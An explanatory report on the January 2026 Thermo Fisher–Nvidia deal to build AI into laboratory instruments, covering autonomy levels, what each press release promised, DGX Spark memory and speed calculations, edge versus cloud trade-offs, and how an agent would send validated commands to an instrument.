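# The Thermo Fisher and Nvidia collaboration on autonomous laboratories

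## What do Thermo Fisher and Nvidia sell, and what is an autonomous laboratory?

Thermo Fisher Scientific is an American supplier of laboratory equipment and services, and Nvidia sells the processors that run much of the world's AI. On 12 January 2026, they announced that they would build Nvidia's computers and AI software into Thermo Fisher's instruments and laboratory software. Kimberly Powell, Nvidia's vice president of healthcare, said in Thermo Fisher's press release that they were building "the fundamental infrastructure of autonomous labs".

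The date was the opening day of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco (Clinical Trials Arena, 2026). Hundreds of companies go there every January to pitch to investors and negotiate deals, according to BioPharma Dive. In the investor's column *Stock Watch*, Smith called it the "biggest investor conference of the year" and wrote that a well-timed merger there can lift share prices across the sector. Companies that announce a partnership at the conference are therefore addressing shareholders at least as much as scientists.

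### The two companies

Thermo Fisher sells nearly everything a laboratory uses and much of what a drug company needs after the laboratory work. In 2025 it had revenue of $44.56 billion and spent $1.4 billion, or about 3% of revenue, on research and development. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Data summary* also lists 124,878 employees.

Thermo Fisher Scientific's *2025 annual report* lists four segments. Analytical Instruments, the most important for the Nvidia deal, sells mass spectrometers (which identify molecules by their mass), chromatography systems (which separate mixtures before measurement) and electron microscopes, along with software and servicing for them. Life Sciences Solutions supplies reagents, instruments and consumables for biological research, and equipment for producing biological drugs. Specialty Diagnostics makes test kits and analysers for hospitals and clinical laboratories.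 Laboratory Products and Biopharma Services sells everyday laboratory supplies, manufactures drugs for other companies, and runs their clinical trials through PPD, a contract research organisation (CRO).

Thermo Fisher also has about 14,000 sales staff, some of them technical specialists. A software partner may benefit more from this sales force than from any single instrument, because the staff already deal with the laboratories that would have to adopt the software.

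Nvidia mainly sells graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the computers built around them. It also offers BioNeMo, a family of software for biology and drug discovery that Nvidia (2026) describes as an open development platform. The tools it announced at the January conference include models that predict the structure of RNA or help ensure that chemists can practically make a drug designed by AI, ready-made procedures for training biological models, and nvMolKit, a chemistry library that runs on GPUs. In June, Nvidia (2026) added a toolkit that lets AI agents use such software. Much of this software is open, so Nvidia presumably earns its money mainly from the computing needed to run it.

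Drug companies are already among Nvidia's large customers and partners. On the same day as the Thermo Fisher announcement, Nvidia (2026) and the drug maker Eli Lilly said they would jointly invest up to $1 billion over five years in a shared AI laboratory. But Nvidia doesn't sell equipment that handles samples, so it needs a company that makes instruments.

### One experiment, step by step

Thermo Fisher says in its release that scientists in most laboratories still do many tasks manually, from designing experiments to interpreting the results. This fits a routine experiment well, though Thermo Fisher sells automation and so has an interest in making the claim.

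*High-Throughput Proteomics Sample Preparation Using a 96-Channel Pipettor and Magnetic Pin Device* (Roumelioti, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow. The researchers' London laboratory does proteomics, the measurement of thousands of proteins at once. It looks in particular for proteins that carry phosphate groups, small chemical tags that cells add and remove to regulate what proteins do.

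People design the experiment by choosing the cells, treatments, controls and number of repeats. Here the purpose was to test the method itself, so one design mixed proteins from human cells, yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* in set ratios, a common way to check that the measured amounts are correct.

Sample preparation takes two days, and people do most of it by hand. They break the cells open, adjust the protein concentration, and add chemicals that stop the proteins from re-forming certain bonds. They then add ethanol, which makes the proteins clump onto magnetic beads, and wash the beads three times. Enzymes cut the proteins overnight into shorter pieces called peptides. The operator then removes salts, uses a second set of beads to capture only the peptides with phosphate groups, and cleans up the sample again. Operators can process 96 samples in parallel with a pipettor that fills a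 whole plate at once and a magnetic device that moves the beads, but a person holds both tools. The equipment costs under $20,000.

A person also has to set up the instrument by choosing the column that separates the peptides, the flow rate, the solvent mixture and the scan settings of the mass spectrometer. The London group used Thermo Fisher machines for this step, and its methods section lists many such values.

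The run itself needs hardly any hands. The chromatography system feeds peptides into the mass spectrometer for about an hour per sample, which for a full plate would mean at least four days of instrument time. (The newest instruments are much faster and can quantify thousands of proteins within minutes, which is why preparation has become the bottleneck.)

Software matches the raw signals to known proteins and estimates their amounts, using thresholds that people set. Scientists then decide what the pattern means and what to do next.

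Machines can do much of the manual work. Thermo Fisher's KingFisher, for example, moves magnetic beads between wells with rods and disposable combs, but it cannot add reagents, so it covers only some of the steps. Automating the whole phosphate workflow would take a pipetting robot, a magnet, a heater-shaker, a spectrophotometer and a pressure unit on one deck. Roumelioti and colleagues knew of only one published system that had them all.

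### Automation and autonomy

If the London laboratory bought that system, a robot would do all the pipetting, load the mass spectrometer and deliver a table of proteins, and nobody would touch a sample for days. This would be laboratory automation, in which machines and software carry out steps that people have specified in advance. The laboratory would not be autonomous, because a scientist would still read the table and plan the next plate.

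An autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory is one in which software chooses, runs and interprets experiments, while people set the goals and limits. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who led the work on two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve, similarly counts a laboratory as self-driving only if the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed loop. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) defines autonomy slightly differently, as automation that works with resilience and independence in a complex, open environment, where automation means any machine taking over actions from a human. A system that closes the loop but stops at the first blocked pipette tip would not fully meet this second definition.

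People in the field often confuse automation with autonomy, and the January press release mentions both. Thermo Fisher's executive vice president, Gianluca Pettiti, spoke of AI coupled with "laboratory automation", while Powell spoke of autonomous labs, which are a much bigger promise.

A recent experiment shows the difference between the two. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) looked for the best oxidant for making an organic dye. The work comes from the University of Toronto group of Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who also lists Nvidia as an affiliation. An AI agent proposed a design, chemists settled the final version, and people prepared 28 small reactions and controls on a plate. A researcher approved limits on the method and the number of measurements, and switched the agent on. The agent then decided the order in which a mass spectrometer measured the wells,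 read each result, flagged two wells as probable failed transfers and ranked the oxidants. During the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

So people did the manual work here and software made the decisions during the run, nearly the reverse of a robotic production line. But the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, so the agent could choose only the order and the repeats. To test how well the agent could select wells, the team replayed the stored data with a cap on the number of measurements. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random order is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and the agent never chose a new reaction to run.

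### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales of laboratory autonomy. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) proposes one for biomedical work. This scale is the easiest to match to real equipment.

| Level | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the steps | All of the steps |
| 1 | Single instruments, such as liquid handlers or sequencers, work automatically | Connect the steps and decide their order |
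| 2 | A group of linked instruments runs a fixed sequence | Schedule the runs and interpret the results |
| 3 | A remote or "cloud" laboratory carries out experiments that users submit as code | Decide the experimental strategy |
| 4 | The system proposes and runs one experiment after another | Set goals and oversee safety |
| 5 | The system also forms hypotheses and interprets results | Very little; so far this exists only in narrow domains |

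The London proteomics experiment is at Level 1. Using the full robot would raise it to Level 2, but adding more pipetting hardware could not raise it to Level 4.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Most of the scales derive from the levels of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International wrote for cars, which Beal and Rogers adapted to biology by treating the investigator as the driver. In their version, the machine closes the loop at Level 3. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, also make Level 3 the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, and King's scale places closed-loop work at Level 3 too. But on Fox and Martens's scale, people still decide all the strategy in a Level 3 laboratory.

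Researchers also disagree about individual laboratories. Tobias and Wahab place A-Lab, a robotic system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4, as do Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at Level 5, full autonomy, which Tobias and Wahab say nobody has yet reached. Level 4 looks right, because A-Lab is given its target compounds and works out how to make them. When a company advertises a level, it is useful to ask which decisions the software makes.

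Tobias and Wahab also describe a scheme that grades hardware and software separately, each from 0 to 3, and combines the two grades into an overall level. Separate grades suit cases like the Toronto experiment, which combined capable software with a hand-prepared plate. They think the software grade matters more for science, since laboratory robots almost never do anything a human worker could not.

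Fox and Martens warn that a well-run Level 2 system may be worth more to its users than a fragile Level 4 prototype. They also warn that clogs, precipitates and contamination, which an experienced technician deals with routinely, can make an autonomous platform fail. Wu and colleagues built a remote control for such problems, so that when a robot arm stalls or drops a vial, a person can steer the arm with a 3D mouse to fix the error.

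### Lab-in-the-loop, agents, inference and the edge

Powell's statement in the January release also used the phrase "lab-in-the-loop", which refers to a cycle in which a model proposes experiments, the laboratory runs them, and the results improve the model. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes such a loop for studying condensates, droplets that form when molecules such as proteins separate out of a solution. A robot mixes a set of formulations, a microscope images them, and a machine-learning model uses the images to pick the next set. The loop is fully automatic, and people define only the range of mixtures to search. The term "lab-in-the-loop" would still apply if technicians did the mixing and sent their results back to the model, so a company can offer it without an autonomous laboratory.

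An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans several steps and acts through other software or equipment. In Nvidia's drug-design example, a scientist asks Anthropic's Claude for molecules that might block a known cancer target, and the agent uses specialised programs to generate and test candidates on a computer. The Toronto agent went further by submitting jobs to a physical instrument. King points out that a wrong command can do more harm than a false sentence, because it can break equipment, waste scarce material or hurt someone.

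Inference means running a trained model on new data. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of old spectra to recognise a bad injection performs inference each time it examines a new spectrum. Edge computing means processing data beside the instrument that produced it instead of in a distant data centre. The Toronto agent used Claude Opus 5, which runs in data centres, in its replay tests. An edge version would need a model small enough to run on a computer in the same room, such as DGX Spark, the desktop machine named in Thermo Fisher's release.

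## What did the two companies announce in January 2026?

Thermo Fisher and Nvidia each published a press release about the deal on 12 January. Thermo Fisher promised instruments and software that would save scientists work, while Nvidia promised software that would run experiments.

### Two press releases

In its release, Thermo Fisher Scientific says the companies will "progressively increase the automation, accuracy and speed of laboratories". They plan to give instruments better AI, connect laboratories and their data to AI software, and help scientists design and perform experiments and analyse the results. Thermo Fisher expects scientists to have fewer manual steps but still be present. The word "autonomous" appears only in the quotation from Nvidia's Powell.

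Thermo Fisher could keep all these promises without building an autonomous laboratory. It could do so just by linking customers' instruments, which would move those customers from Level 1 to Level 2 on Fox and Martens's scale. Even a program that suggests settings for a mass spectrometer would remove a manual step.

Nvidia covered the deal in one part of a longer release about BioNeMo, which also names Lilly and more than a dozen other companies. It says the aim is to turn research laboratories into "scalable, automated data factories", and it lists three lines of work:

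- DGX Spark would coordinate "autonomous lab workflows" and link computing beside the instruments with computing in the cloud.
- With NeMo, Nvidia's software suite for building language models and AI agents, the companies would develop agents that write protocols, run experiments and check quality "without continuous human intervention".
- BioNeMo tools would interpret the output of instruments as it arrives.

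The agents are the most ambitious part of the announcement, though the companies promise less than they seem to. Human intervention wouldn't be continuous even if people approved every protocol and stepped in every hour. The Toronto agent already worked for hours without a message from a researcher. Agents can also write protocols without choosing the experiments, which a scientist could do. If the agents chose the next experiment too, the laboratory would be close to Level 4. Nvidia doesn't say in the passage on Thermo Fisher that they would, although elsewhere in the release it writes of "closing the loop between experimentation and AI".

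Nvidia also says Thermo Fisher had announced a collaboration to make "laboratories increasingly autonomous". Thermo Fisher's release has no such statement, and neither release quotes anyone from Thermo Fisher about autonomy.

The difference probably reflects what each company sells. Nvidia benefits if software makes more of a laboratory's decisions, because the laboratory then needs more computing. Thermo Fisher sells to scientists and laboratory managers, who have to answer for their results and may prefer to hear that the software will assist them.

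Powell gave a more modest and concrete account at a press briefing before the conference. According to pharmaphorum's *NVIDIA announces Lilly, Thermo Fisher collaborations at JPM*, the companies would start with a DGX Spark on the laboratory bench. Agents for quality control and analysis would flag anomalies, validate results and recommend adjustments "before the next run". A scientist would presumably decide whether to follow the recommendations.

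Such an agent could be useful in a laboratory like the London one, where a full plate takes days to measure. If the signal began to fade after the tenth of 96 samples, the agent could suggest checking the column before the other 86 were wasted. An agent like this does much less than an autonomous laboratory would, but it is probably the best guide to what the companies meant to build first.

### What the companies didn't disclose

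Neither company disclosed financial terms, as Fierce Biotech noted in *Thermo Fisher Scientific teams up with Nvidia, TetraScience* (2026). Thermo Fisher may be paying Nvidia for hardware and engineering help, Nvidia may be investing in the work, or each may be covering its own costs.

On its earnings call a few weeks later, Thermo Fisher evidently wasn't presenting the deal to shareholders as a notable source of sales for 2026. Statementdog's transcript of the call, *賽默飛世爾科技 (TMO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, shows that the chief executive, Marc Casper, mentioned an "interesting collaboration with NVIDIA" in one sentence of an answer about the Analytical Instruments segment. His prepared remarks named OpenAI and not Nvidia, but they reviewed 2025, before the Nvidia deal. The company's 2026 revenue forecast of $46.3 billion to $47.2 billion is stronger evidence. The finance chief went through the assumptions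 behind it, including exchange rates, tariffs and recent acquisitions, and didn't mention Nvidia.

The companies also didn't say which instruments the deal covers. Casper's answer suggests that it includes the mass spectrometers and microscopes of the Analytical Instruments segment. After the conference, Somers gave only one example, the Attune CytPix, in *AI ecosystem*, an article on Thermo Fisher's website. The CytPix is a flow cytometer, an instrument that measures cells one by one as they pass through a laser beam, and it also photographs them. Somers writes that with AI, the instrument "could help interpret research objectives", guide the analysis and offer recommendations. Somers presents this as a possibility and doesn't announce a product.

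The companies announced no performance targets and no dates for a prototype, a trial at a customer's laboratory or a product. Thermo Fisher promises more accuracy and speed but doesn't say compared with what or how it would measure either, so almost any improved product would fulfill the promise. Accuracy could mean fewer pipetting errors or fewer wrongly identified proteins, and speed could mean more samples per day or fewer weeks until a scientist has an answer.

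Neither company said whether the deal is exclusive. Nvidia clearly remained largely free to choose other partners, because the same release names other laboratory automation companies that it works with, including HighRes Biosolutions and Opentrons. In October 2026 it also partnered with Danaher, a competitor of Thermo Fisher (Robinson, 2026, *Danaher and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Science*). Thermo Fisher has other AI partners too. Somers counts four collaborations announced in four months, with Nvidia, OpenAI, the data company TetraScience and BenchSci, whose software helps scientists choose experiments and laboratory products. Thermo Fisher and Nvidia could still have agreed on exclusivity for something narrower, such as a jointly developed agent.

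For a drug company, the most important omission may be who owns the data. A customer that joins a lab-in-the-loop will want to know whether its unpublished results could improve a model that Thermo Fisher or Nvidia then offers to a competitor. The data could in principle stay in the building on a DGX Spark, but Nvidia's plan extends to the cloud, and the companies did not say in either release what would leave the laboratory or who could use it.

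### What the legal wording means

Both releases end with a legal notice about "forward-looking statements", or what a company expects to happen. US securities law gives companies some protection against investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they label the forecasts and warn of the risks. Companies listed in the US routinely include such notices, so these aren't a sign that Thermo Fisher or Nvidia doubted the project.

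The collaboration itself is a fact, but Thermo Fisher Scientific counts its effect "on scientific workflows and our business generally" as a forecast. That includes almost everything a laboratory would care about, such as the reduction in manual steps.

Nvidia's list of risks is mostly generic, but a few fit laboratory instruments well. Customers may not accept its partners' products, industry standards and interfaces may change, and its technology may lose performance "when integrated into systems". Both companies disclaim any duty to update their forecasts, although Nvidia makes an exception for updates required by law. They could therefore drop an agent or delay an instrument without announcing it, so a lack of news doesn't necessarily mean the work is on track.

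Nvidia then adds a paragraph that matters more to buyers than to investors. The company warns that much of what the release describes is not finished, and that customers will get it only if and when it is ready. It adds that its statements are not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation", and that it accepts no liability if a product or feature arrives late or never. A laboratory choosing a mass spectrometer in January 2026 therefore had no good reason to pay extra for agents from this collaboration unless Thermo Fisher agreed to put them in the purchase contract.

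The paragraph applies to the whole release, including tools unrelated to Thermo Fisher, so it doesn't prove that the work with Thermo Fisher was at an early stage. The lack of dates and named instruments is better evidence of that. Nvidia left the paragraph out of its release about the Lilly laboratory, perhaps because that release mainly announces an investment.

### Comparison with the Lilly and OpenAI deals

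Two other deals are good comparisons because each involves one of the same companies. Nvidia announced the Lilly laboratory on the same day, and Thermo Fisher had announced its agreement with OpenAI on 16 October 2025.

| | Thermo Fisher and Nvidia | Lilly and Nvidia | Thermo Fisher and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No figure | Up to $1 billion over five years | No figure |
| Where the AI will work | Instruments and laboratory software, without names | A shared laboratory in South San Francisco | Clinical trials, a drug-development service and staff's daily work |
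| Start | No date | Early 2026 | No date |
| Numerical performance targets | None | None | None |

The Lilly plan is much more concrete. Nvidia and Lilly say in their joint announcement that the money will pay for staff, infrastructure and computing, and that Lilly's scientists will work beside Nvidia's engineers. The first task is to connect Lilly's physical laboratories with its computational ones, so that AI-assisted experiments can run around the clock. Pharmaphorum reported that Nvidia expected the site to open by the end of March. The Thermo Fisher announcement contains no comparable verifiable target.

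Even the Lilly figure of "up to" $1 billion is a ceiling, so the partners could spend far less and still keep their word. They also didn't say how they would split the cost. At the briefing, Powell instead spoke of "over a billion dollars", and Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Nvidia tag on partnership with new AI co-innovation lab, $1B investment* (2026) reported "more than $1 billion". Both versions make $1 billion a minimum, but the written announcement is the safer source.

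Lilly is setting up a laboratory for its own research, while Thermo Fisher has to develop products that many laboratories will buy. Companies often keep product plans quiet because customers may delay a purchase if they know a better model is coming. Some of the vagueness is therefore normal, but it still makes the Thermo Fisher deal harder to judge from outside.

In *NVIDIA adds Thermo Fisher to growing roster of healthcare AI partnerships*, an article for the trade magazine R&D World, Buntz (2026) called the Nvidia news "lighter on details" than Thermo Fisher's pact with OpenAI. Judging by Thermo Fisher's own statements, this seems right. In the OpenAI announcement, Thermo Fisher Scientific (2025) named its clinical research business, PPD, and a drug-development service called Accelerator as early focuses, and said its staff would get ChatGPT Enterprise.

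However, the OpenAI announcement doesn't include a sum, timetable or numerical target either. Its advantage is that it specifies where in the company the AI will be used. Buntz also doesn't discuss Nvidia's three lines of work, which are quite specific about the tasks the software should perform. The gap in detail is smaller when both January releases are considered than when Thermo Fisher's is read alone.

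### How the press reported the deal

Nvidia's blog post about the conference is mostly about Lilly and has one sentence on Thermo Fisher. It also says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave signed DGX Spark computers to more than a dozen leaders in AI and drug discovery. The DGX Spark, the desktop computer at the centre of the Thermo Fisher deal, was therefore already a finished product, and the remaining work was to write the agents and connect them to the instruments.

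Coverage of the deal varied partly because journalists used different press releases. Fierce Biotech quoted Nvidia's and described a project to build "autonomous laboratory infrastructure". Chromatography Online (2026) cited Thermo Fisher's and gave the goal as laboratories that are "more automated, connected, and efficient". The Analytical Scientist described the deal in a news round-up as a first step towards lab-in-the-loop science.

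Some articles claimed more than either company did. In *New AI Collaboration Between Thermo Fisher Scientific and NVIDIA Signals Shift*, a Lab Manager article written with the help of generative AI, Gaulin says that instruments of this kind can improve a laboratory's performance without a proportional increase in staff. Neither release makes any claim about staffing. Gaulin's more useful point is that laboratory managers may have to sort out rules for handling data, connections between equipment from different suppliers, and training before they adopt such tools.

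Kerravala (2026) made a more serious error in *Nvidia Expands AI Healthcare Push With Lilly, Thermo Fisher*, writing that the two companies had already "built and deployed" the agents for quality control and analysis. Neither release includes this claim. The rest of Kerravala's sentence closely matches Powell's remarks at the briefing, but pharmaphorum quotes Powell in the present tense, saying that the companies "build and employ" such agents. The companies may have had a prototype by then, but Kerravala most likely turned a description of the plan into a report of finished work.

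## How would Nvidia's hardware and software run a laboratory instrument?

Thermo Fisher and Nvidia haven't published a full architecture for their collaboration. Their January releases name the main parts but don't specify which program would send commands to an instrument, which AI models would run on the bench or what would go to the cloud. Nvidia's technical documentation and independent tests of its hardware suggest a plausible design, though the companies may be building something different.

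Somers gave the example of the Attune CytPix, a flow cytometer that scientists use in fields such as cell therapy. Suppose a laboratory freezes T cells, a type of immune cell, to ship to hospitals as a treatment, and too many die when they thaw. The freezing solution contains DMSO, a solvent that protects cells from ice but is also toxic to them, so the best concentration is probably somewhere in the middle. The laboratory decides to test eight concentrations three times each, for a total of 24 samples.

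The cytometer would count the surviving cells. As each cell crosses the laser beam, detectors measure how it scatters light and how brightly any fluorescent dyes glow. The scattering depends on the cell's size and internal structure. One dye enters only dead cells, and an antibody carries a second dye only to T cells. The camera's pictures help tell single cells from pairs stuck together.

### The layers

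| Layer | Likely job in the T cell experiment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cytometer and its control software | Pump the samples, run the lasers, record the signals | How such instruments normally work; the link to Nvidia's software is inferred |
| DGX Spark | Run AI models beside the cytometer and coordinate the work | Nvidia's release |
| Agents built with NeMo | Draft the protocol, start the run, check quality | Nvidia's release; the commands they would use are inferred |
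| BioNeMo tools | Help interpret the results | Nvidia's release, which doesn't mention cytometry |
| Cloud | Run larger models, train new ones, store data | Nvidia's release mentions the link; the division of work is inferred |

The control software would probably stay on the instrument's own computer, because it has to keep up with pumps and detectors, and DGX Spark is poorly suited to tasks with strict timing. *Ripple* (2026), a study of how processors share this machine's memory, found that running an AI model slows down such tasks because both compete for the same memory. The chip has no direct way to reserve a share for either. If a language model started a long answer during a measurement, the control software might lose data or stop a pump late.

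Separate computers also let the laboratory keep using the cytometer when the AI software crashes or needs an update. Moving the instrument's software to DGX Spark would be awkward because such software is usually written for Windows on Intel-type processors, while DGX Spark runs Linux on an Arm processor. The simplest arrangement is to connect the two computers with a network cable.

### What DGX Spark can run

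DGX Spark is a box 15 cm square and 5 cm high that weighs 1.2 kg, so it would fit beside almost any instrument. According to Nvidia's *Hardware Overview*, its GB10 chip combines a 20-core general-purpose processor with a Blackwell-generation GPU. The two share 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which they can read at up to 273 GB per second (the memory bandwidth).

Nvidia advertises a peak speed of one petaflop, or a million billion calculations per second. The figure applies to calculations with 4-bit numbers in models with "sparsity", meaning the chip can skip their many zero values. Most models would run well below the peak. The peak hardly matters for a language model that serves one user, because the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

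The price of a DGX Spark has risen by three quarters since its launch. It first sold for $3,999, and Nvidia's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised this to $4,699, citing a shortage of memory chips. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reported that by October the 128 GB version cost $6,995 and Nvidia's partners were offering a 64 GB version for $4,999. Even the higher price is small compared with that of a research cytometer, but the increase would matter to a laboratory that wanted one box per instrument.

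Two short calculations show which language models the machine can use. The first is whether the model fits. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and it takes up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB.

This fits easily, and would also fit in the 64 GB version. At 16 bits, a common precision for newly trained models, the same model needs 140 GB and doesn't fit in either.

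The second calculation gives a ceiling on speed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gives the ceiling for a single user as the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the parameters:

273 GB per second ÷ 35 GB per token = 7.8 tokens per second.

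| Model size | Bits per parameter | Memory for parameters | Fits in 128 GB? | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | Yes | 68 |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | Yes | 7.8 |
| 70 billion | 8 | 70 GB | Yes | 3.9 |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | No | – |
| 200 billion | 4 | 100 GB | Yes, with little to spare | 2.7 |

The last row is the largest model size that Nvidia says one machine supports. The operating system and the text the model is working on also need memory, so a long laboratory protocol might not fit alongside a model that big.

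Measured speeds are fairly close to the theoretical maximum. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), models that use all their parameters for every token took 1.12 to 1.27 times the theoretical minimum time per token. A 70-billion-parameter model that performed equally well would write 6 to 7 tokens per second, about as fast as most people read. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for an agent, which may write thousands of tokens of plans and commands before it finishes a job. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, tested a 70-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter model on DGX Spark and concluded that models this large suit prototyping and experimentation.

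The memory is slow because Nvidia chose a type cheap enough to install in large amounts. The RTX 5070, a graphics card for desktop computers, reads its memory at 672 GB per second, about two and a half times as fast. But that card has only 12 GB, so the 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on it.

The most effective way around the ceiling is probably to choose a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. At 8 bits per parameter, it reads roughly 3 GB per token, which puts its ceiling near 90 tokens per second. All 30 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, but DGX Spark is well suited to holding large models. Nvidia promotes a similar model, Qwen3.6 35B, for running agents on the machine.

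Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass through its parameters. If several predictions are right, the machine produces several tokens while reading the parameters from memory only once. *Hibana* (2026), a system that uses this method on DGX Spark, has to adjust how much it predicts because the small model also uses memory bandwidth.

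A laboratory could also buy a second machine and link the two, but it should try a smaller version of the model first. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* found that storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cut response times more than adding a second DGX Spark did. This rounding can make a model less accurate, so the laboratory would have to test the smaller version on its own protocols.

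These limits apply to language models, but a program that sorts pictures of cells can be far smaller. An image classifier with 25 million parameters, a common size, takes up 50 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and DGX Spark could run it on large batches of pictures at once. The machine is therefore much better suited to sorting pictures of the T cells than to planning the experiment.

### Edge or cloud

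Short delays are only a partly convincing reason to use edge computing for the cytometer, though companies often justify it that way. Suppose 2,000 cells per second pass the laser and the laboratory measures 50,000 per sample, so each sample takes 25 seconds. *SiliconBench* (2026) timed a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on DGX Spark. With one user, it typically began to answer within 22 to 78 milliseconds, although one combination of software and task took half a second. Even in the fastest case, 44 more cells would have passed before the first word, so no language model can judge cells one by one at this rate, wherever it runs.

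A model can review a summary every few seconds, and a cloud model could do this too. Sending data over the internet usually adds only a fraction of a second, and data-centre GPUs may generate text faster than DGX Spark, according to the Spark guide from vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running language models. At 6 to 7 tokens per second, the 70-billion-parameter model on the bench would need about 45 seconds to write a 300-token answer, and the sample would be finished by then. In the London proteomics laboratory, where each sample takes about an hour, neither delay would matter.

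An edge computer has a clearer advantage when the internet connection fails, because an overnight run can continue. The laboratory can also keep the same version of a local model for years. Cloud providers replace their models, and the laboratory may then have to retest its procedure with the new one.

The volume of data matters more for some instruments than for others. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so over a link of 1 gigabit per second it takes

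8,000 billion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours, if nobody else is using the link. Ten instruments that each produced a terabyte a day would occupy it for 22 hours out of 24. Electron microscopes can produce this much. DGX Spark has a port for 10 gigabits per second, which cuts the time to about 13 minutes, but only between machines in the same building unless the laboratory's internet connection is equally fast.

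The T cell experiment would produce much less data. It measures 1.2 million cells, and if the cytometer stored 15 numbers of 4 bytes for each cell, the measurements would take up 72 megabytes. A 10-kilobyte picture of every cell would add 12 gigabytes, which the 1-gigabit link could carry in about a minute and a half. These are round figures for illustration, not the specifications of the CytPix. So this laboratory wouldn't need to process its data on the bench because of data volume alone.

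Confidentiality might be a reason to run the model locally, since a local model can keep a company's results in the building. Nvidia describes a setup for DGX Spark in which a program called a router sends sensitive tasks to a local model and general reasoning to a stronger model in the cloud.

It is hard to decide which laboratory data is sensitive. Keeping the 12 GB of pictures on the bench and sending the cloud model a small table with the survival rate at each concentration would expose the more sensitive data, because a competitor would learn far more from the table than from a million pictures of T cells. Even the question sent to the model can reveal what the company is working on. Someone at the laboratory would have to write the router's rules with this in mind. The safest rule would keep all planning local, but that would mean using a weaker model.

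vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's cloud service, so a developer can switch an agent between a local and a hosted model by changing an address. The agent may then behave differently because a different model selects its commands.

### NeMo and the commands to the instrument

The two companies describe NeMo differently. Thermo Fisher Scientific writes of "models, such as NVIDIA NeMo™ and NVIDIA BioNeMo™", and Gaulin calls both "foundation models". Nvidia calls NeMo a software suite. Nvidia is right about its own product, so someone still has to choose a language model, adapt it and link it to an instrument such as a cytometer before Thermo Fisher can start asking it questions.

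NeMo has tools for most stages of this work, including preparing training data, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples), testing the result, searching documents and restricting what a model may output. The NeMo Agent Toolkit connects models to other programs. A developer could use one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models or an open model from another company. Neither release specifies which of these parts Thermo Fisher is using.

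Thermo Fisher could contribute most through fine-tuning. It has the manuals, service records and example data for its instruments, and a general language model was probably trained on little of this material. DGX Spark can fine-tune models with up to about 70 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's figures in The Decoder's *Early reviews suggest Nvidia may have found another way*. But it would make more sense for Thermo Fisher to do this once in a data centre than for every customer to do it on the bench.

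To operate the cytometer, an agent would go through the instrument's programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that the control software accepts from other programs. Neither release describes such an interface for the CytPix, but the general method is well established:

1. A developer writes a list of the commands that the agent may use, with the settings and permitted values for each. One command might start a measurement and require a sample position, a volume and a flow rate.
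2. The language model receives this list together with the goal and the current state of the instrument. It responds with a short structured text, such as the command to start, position B3, 100 microlitres, 200 microlitres per minute.
3. An ordinary program checks the text against the permitted values. If the flow rate is too high, the program rejects the command and returns an error to the model.
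4. If the command passes, the program sends it to the control software, which moves the pumps and switches on the lasers.
5. The control software returns a status or a result, the program adds this to the model's input, and the model chooses the next command.

The language model therefore only produces text, and the program in the third step determines what can reach the instrument, which is a good reason to put limits there. A developer could instead write "never exceed 500 microlitres per minute" in the model's instructions, but models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and a comparison of two numbers doesn't fail in this way. The check can still miss errors, such as a command to measure position B3 when the sample is in B4, because the settings themselves are valid.

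Nvidia also offers NemoClaw, which runs an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to everything else. Nvidia's instructions for DGX Spark advise developers to verify that the agent's commands "look right before expanding its permissions". For the cytometer, this could mean that the agent at first only reads results, later suggests commands for a person to approve, and then runs samples of plastic beads before it is trusted with a patient's cells. Any laboratory that lets an agent run equipment has to decide which permissions it should eventually have and what records it should keep.

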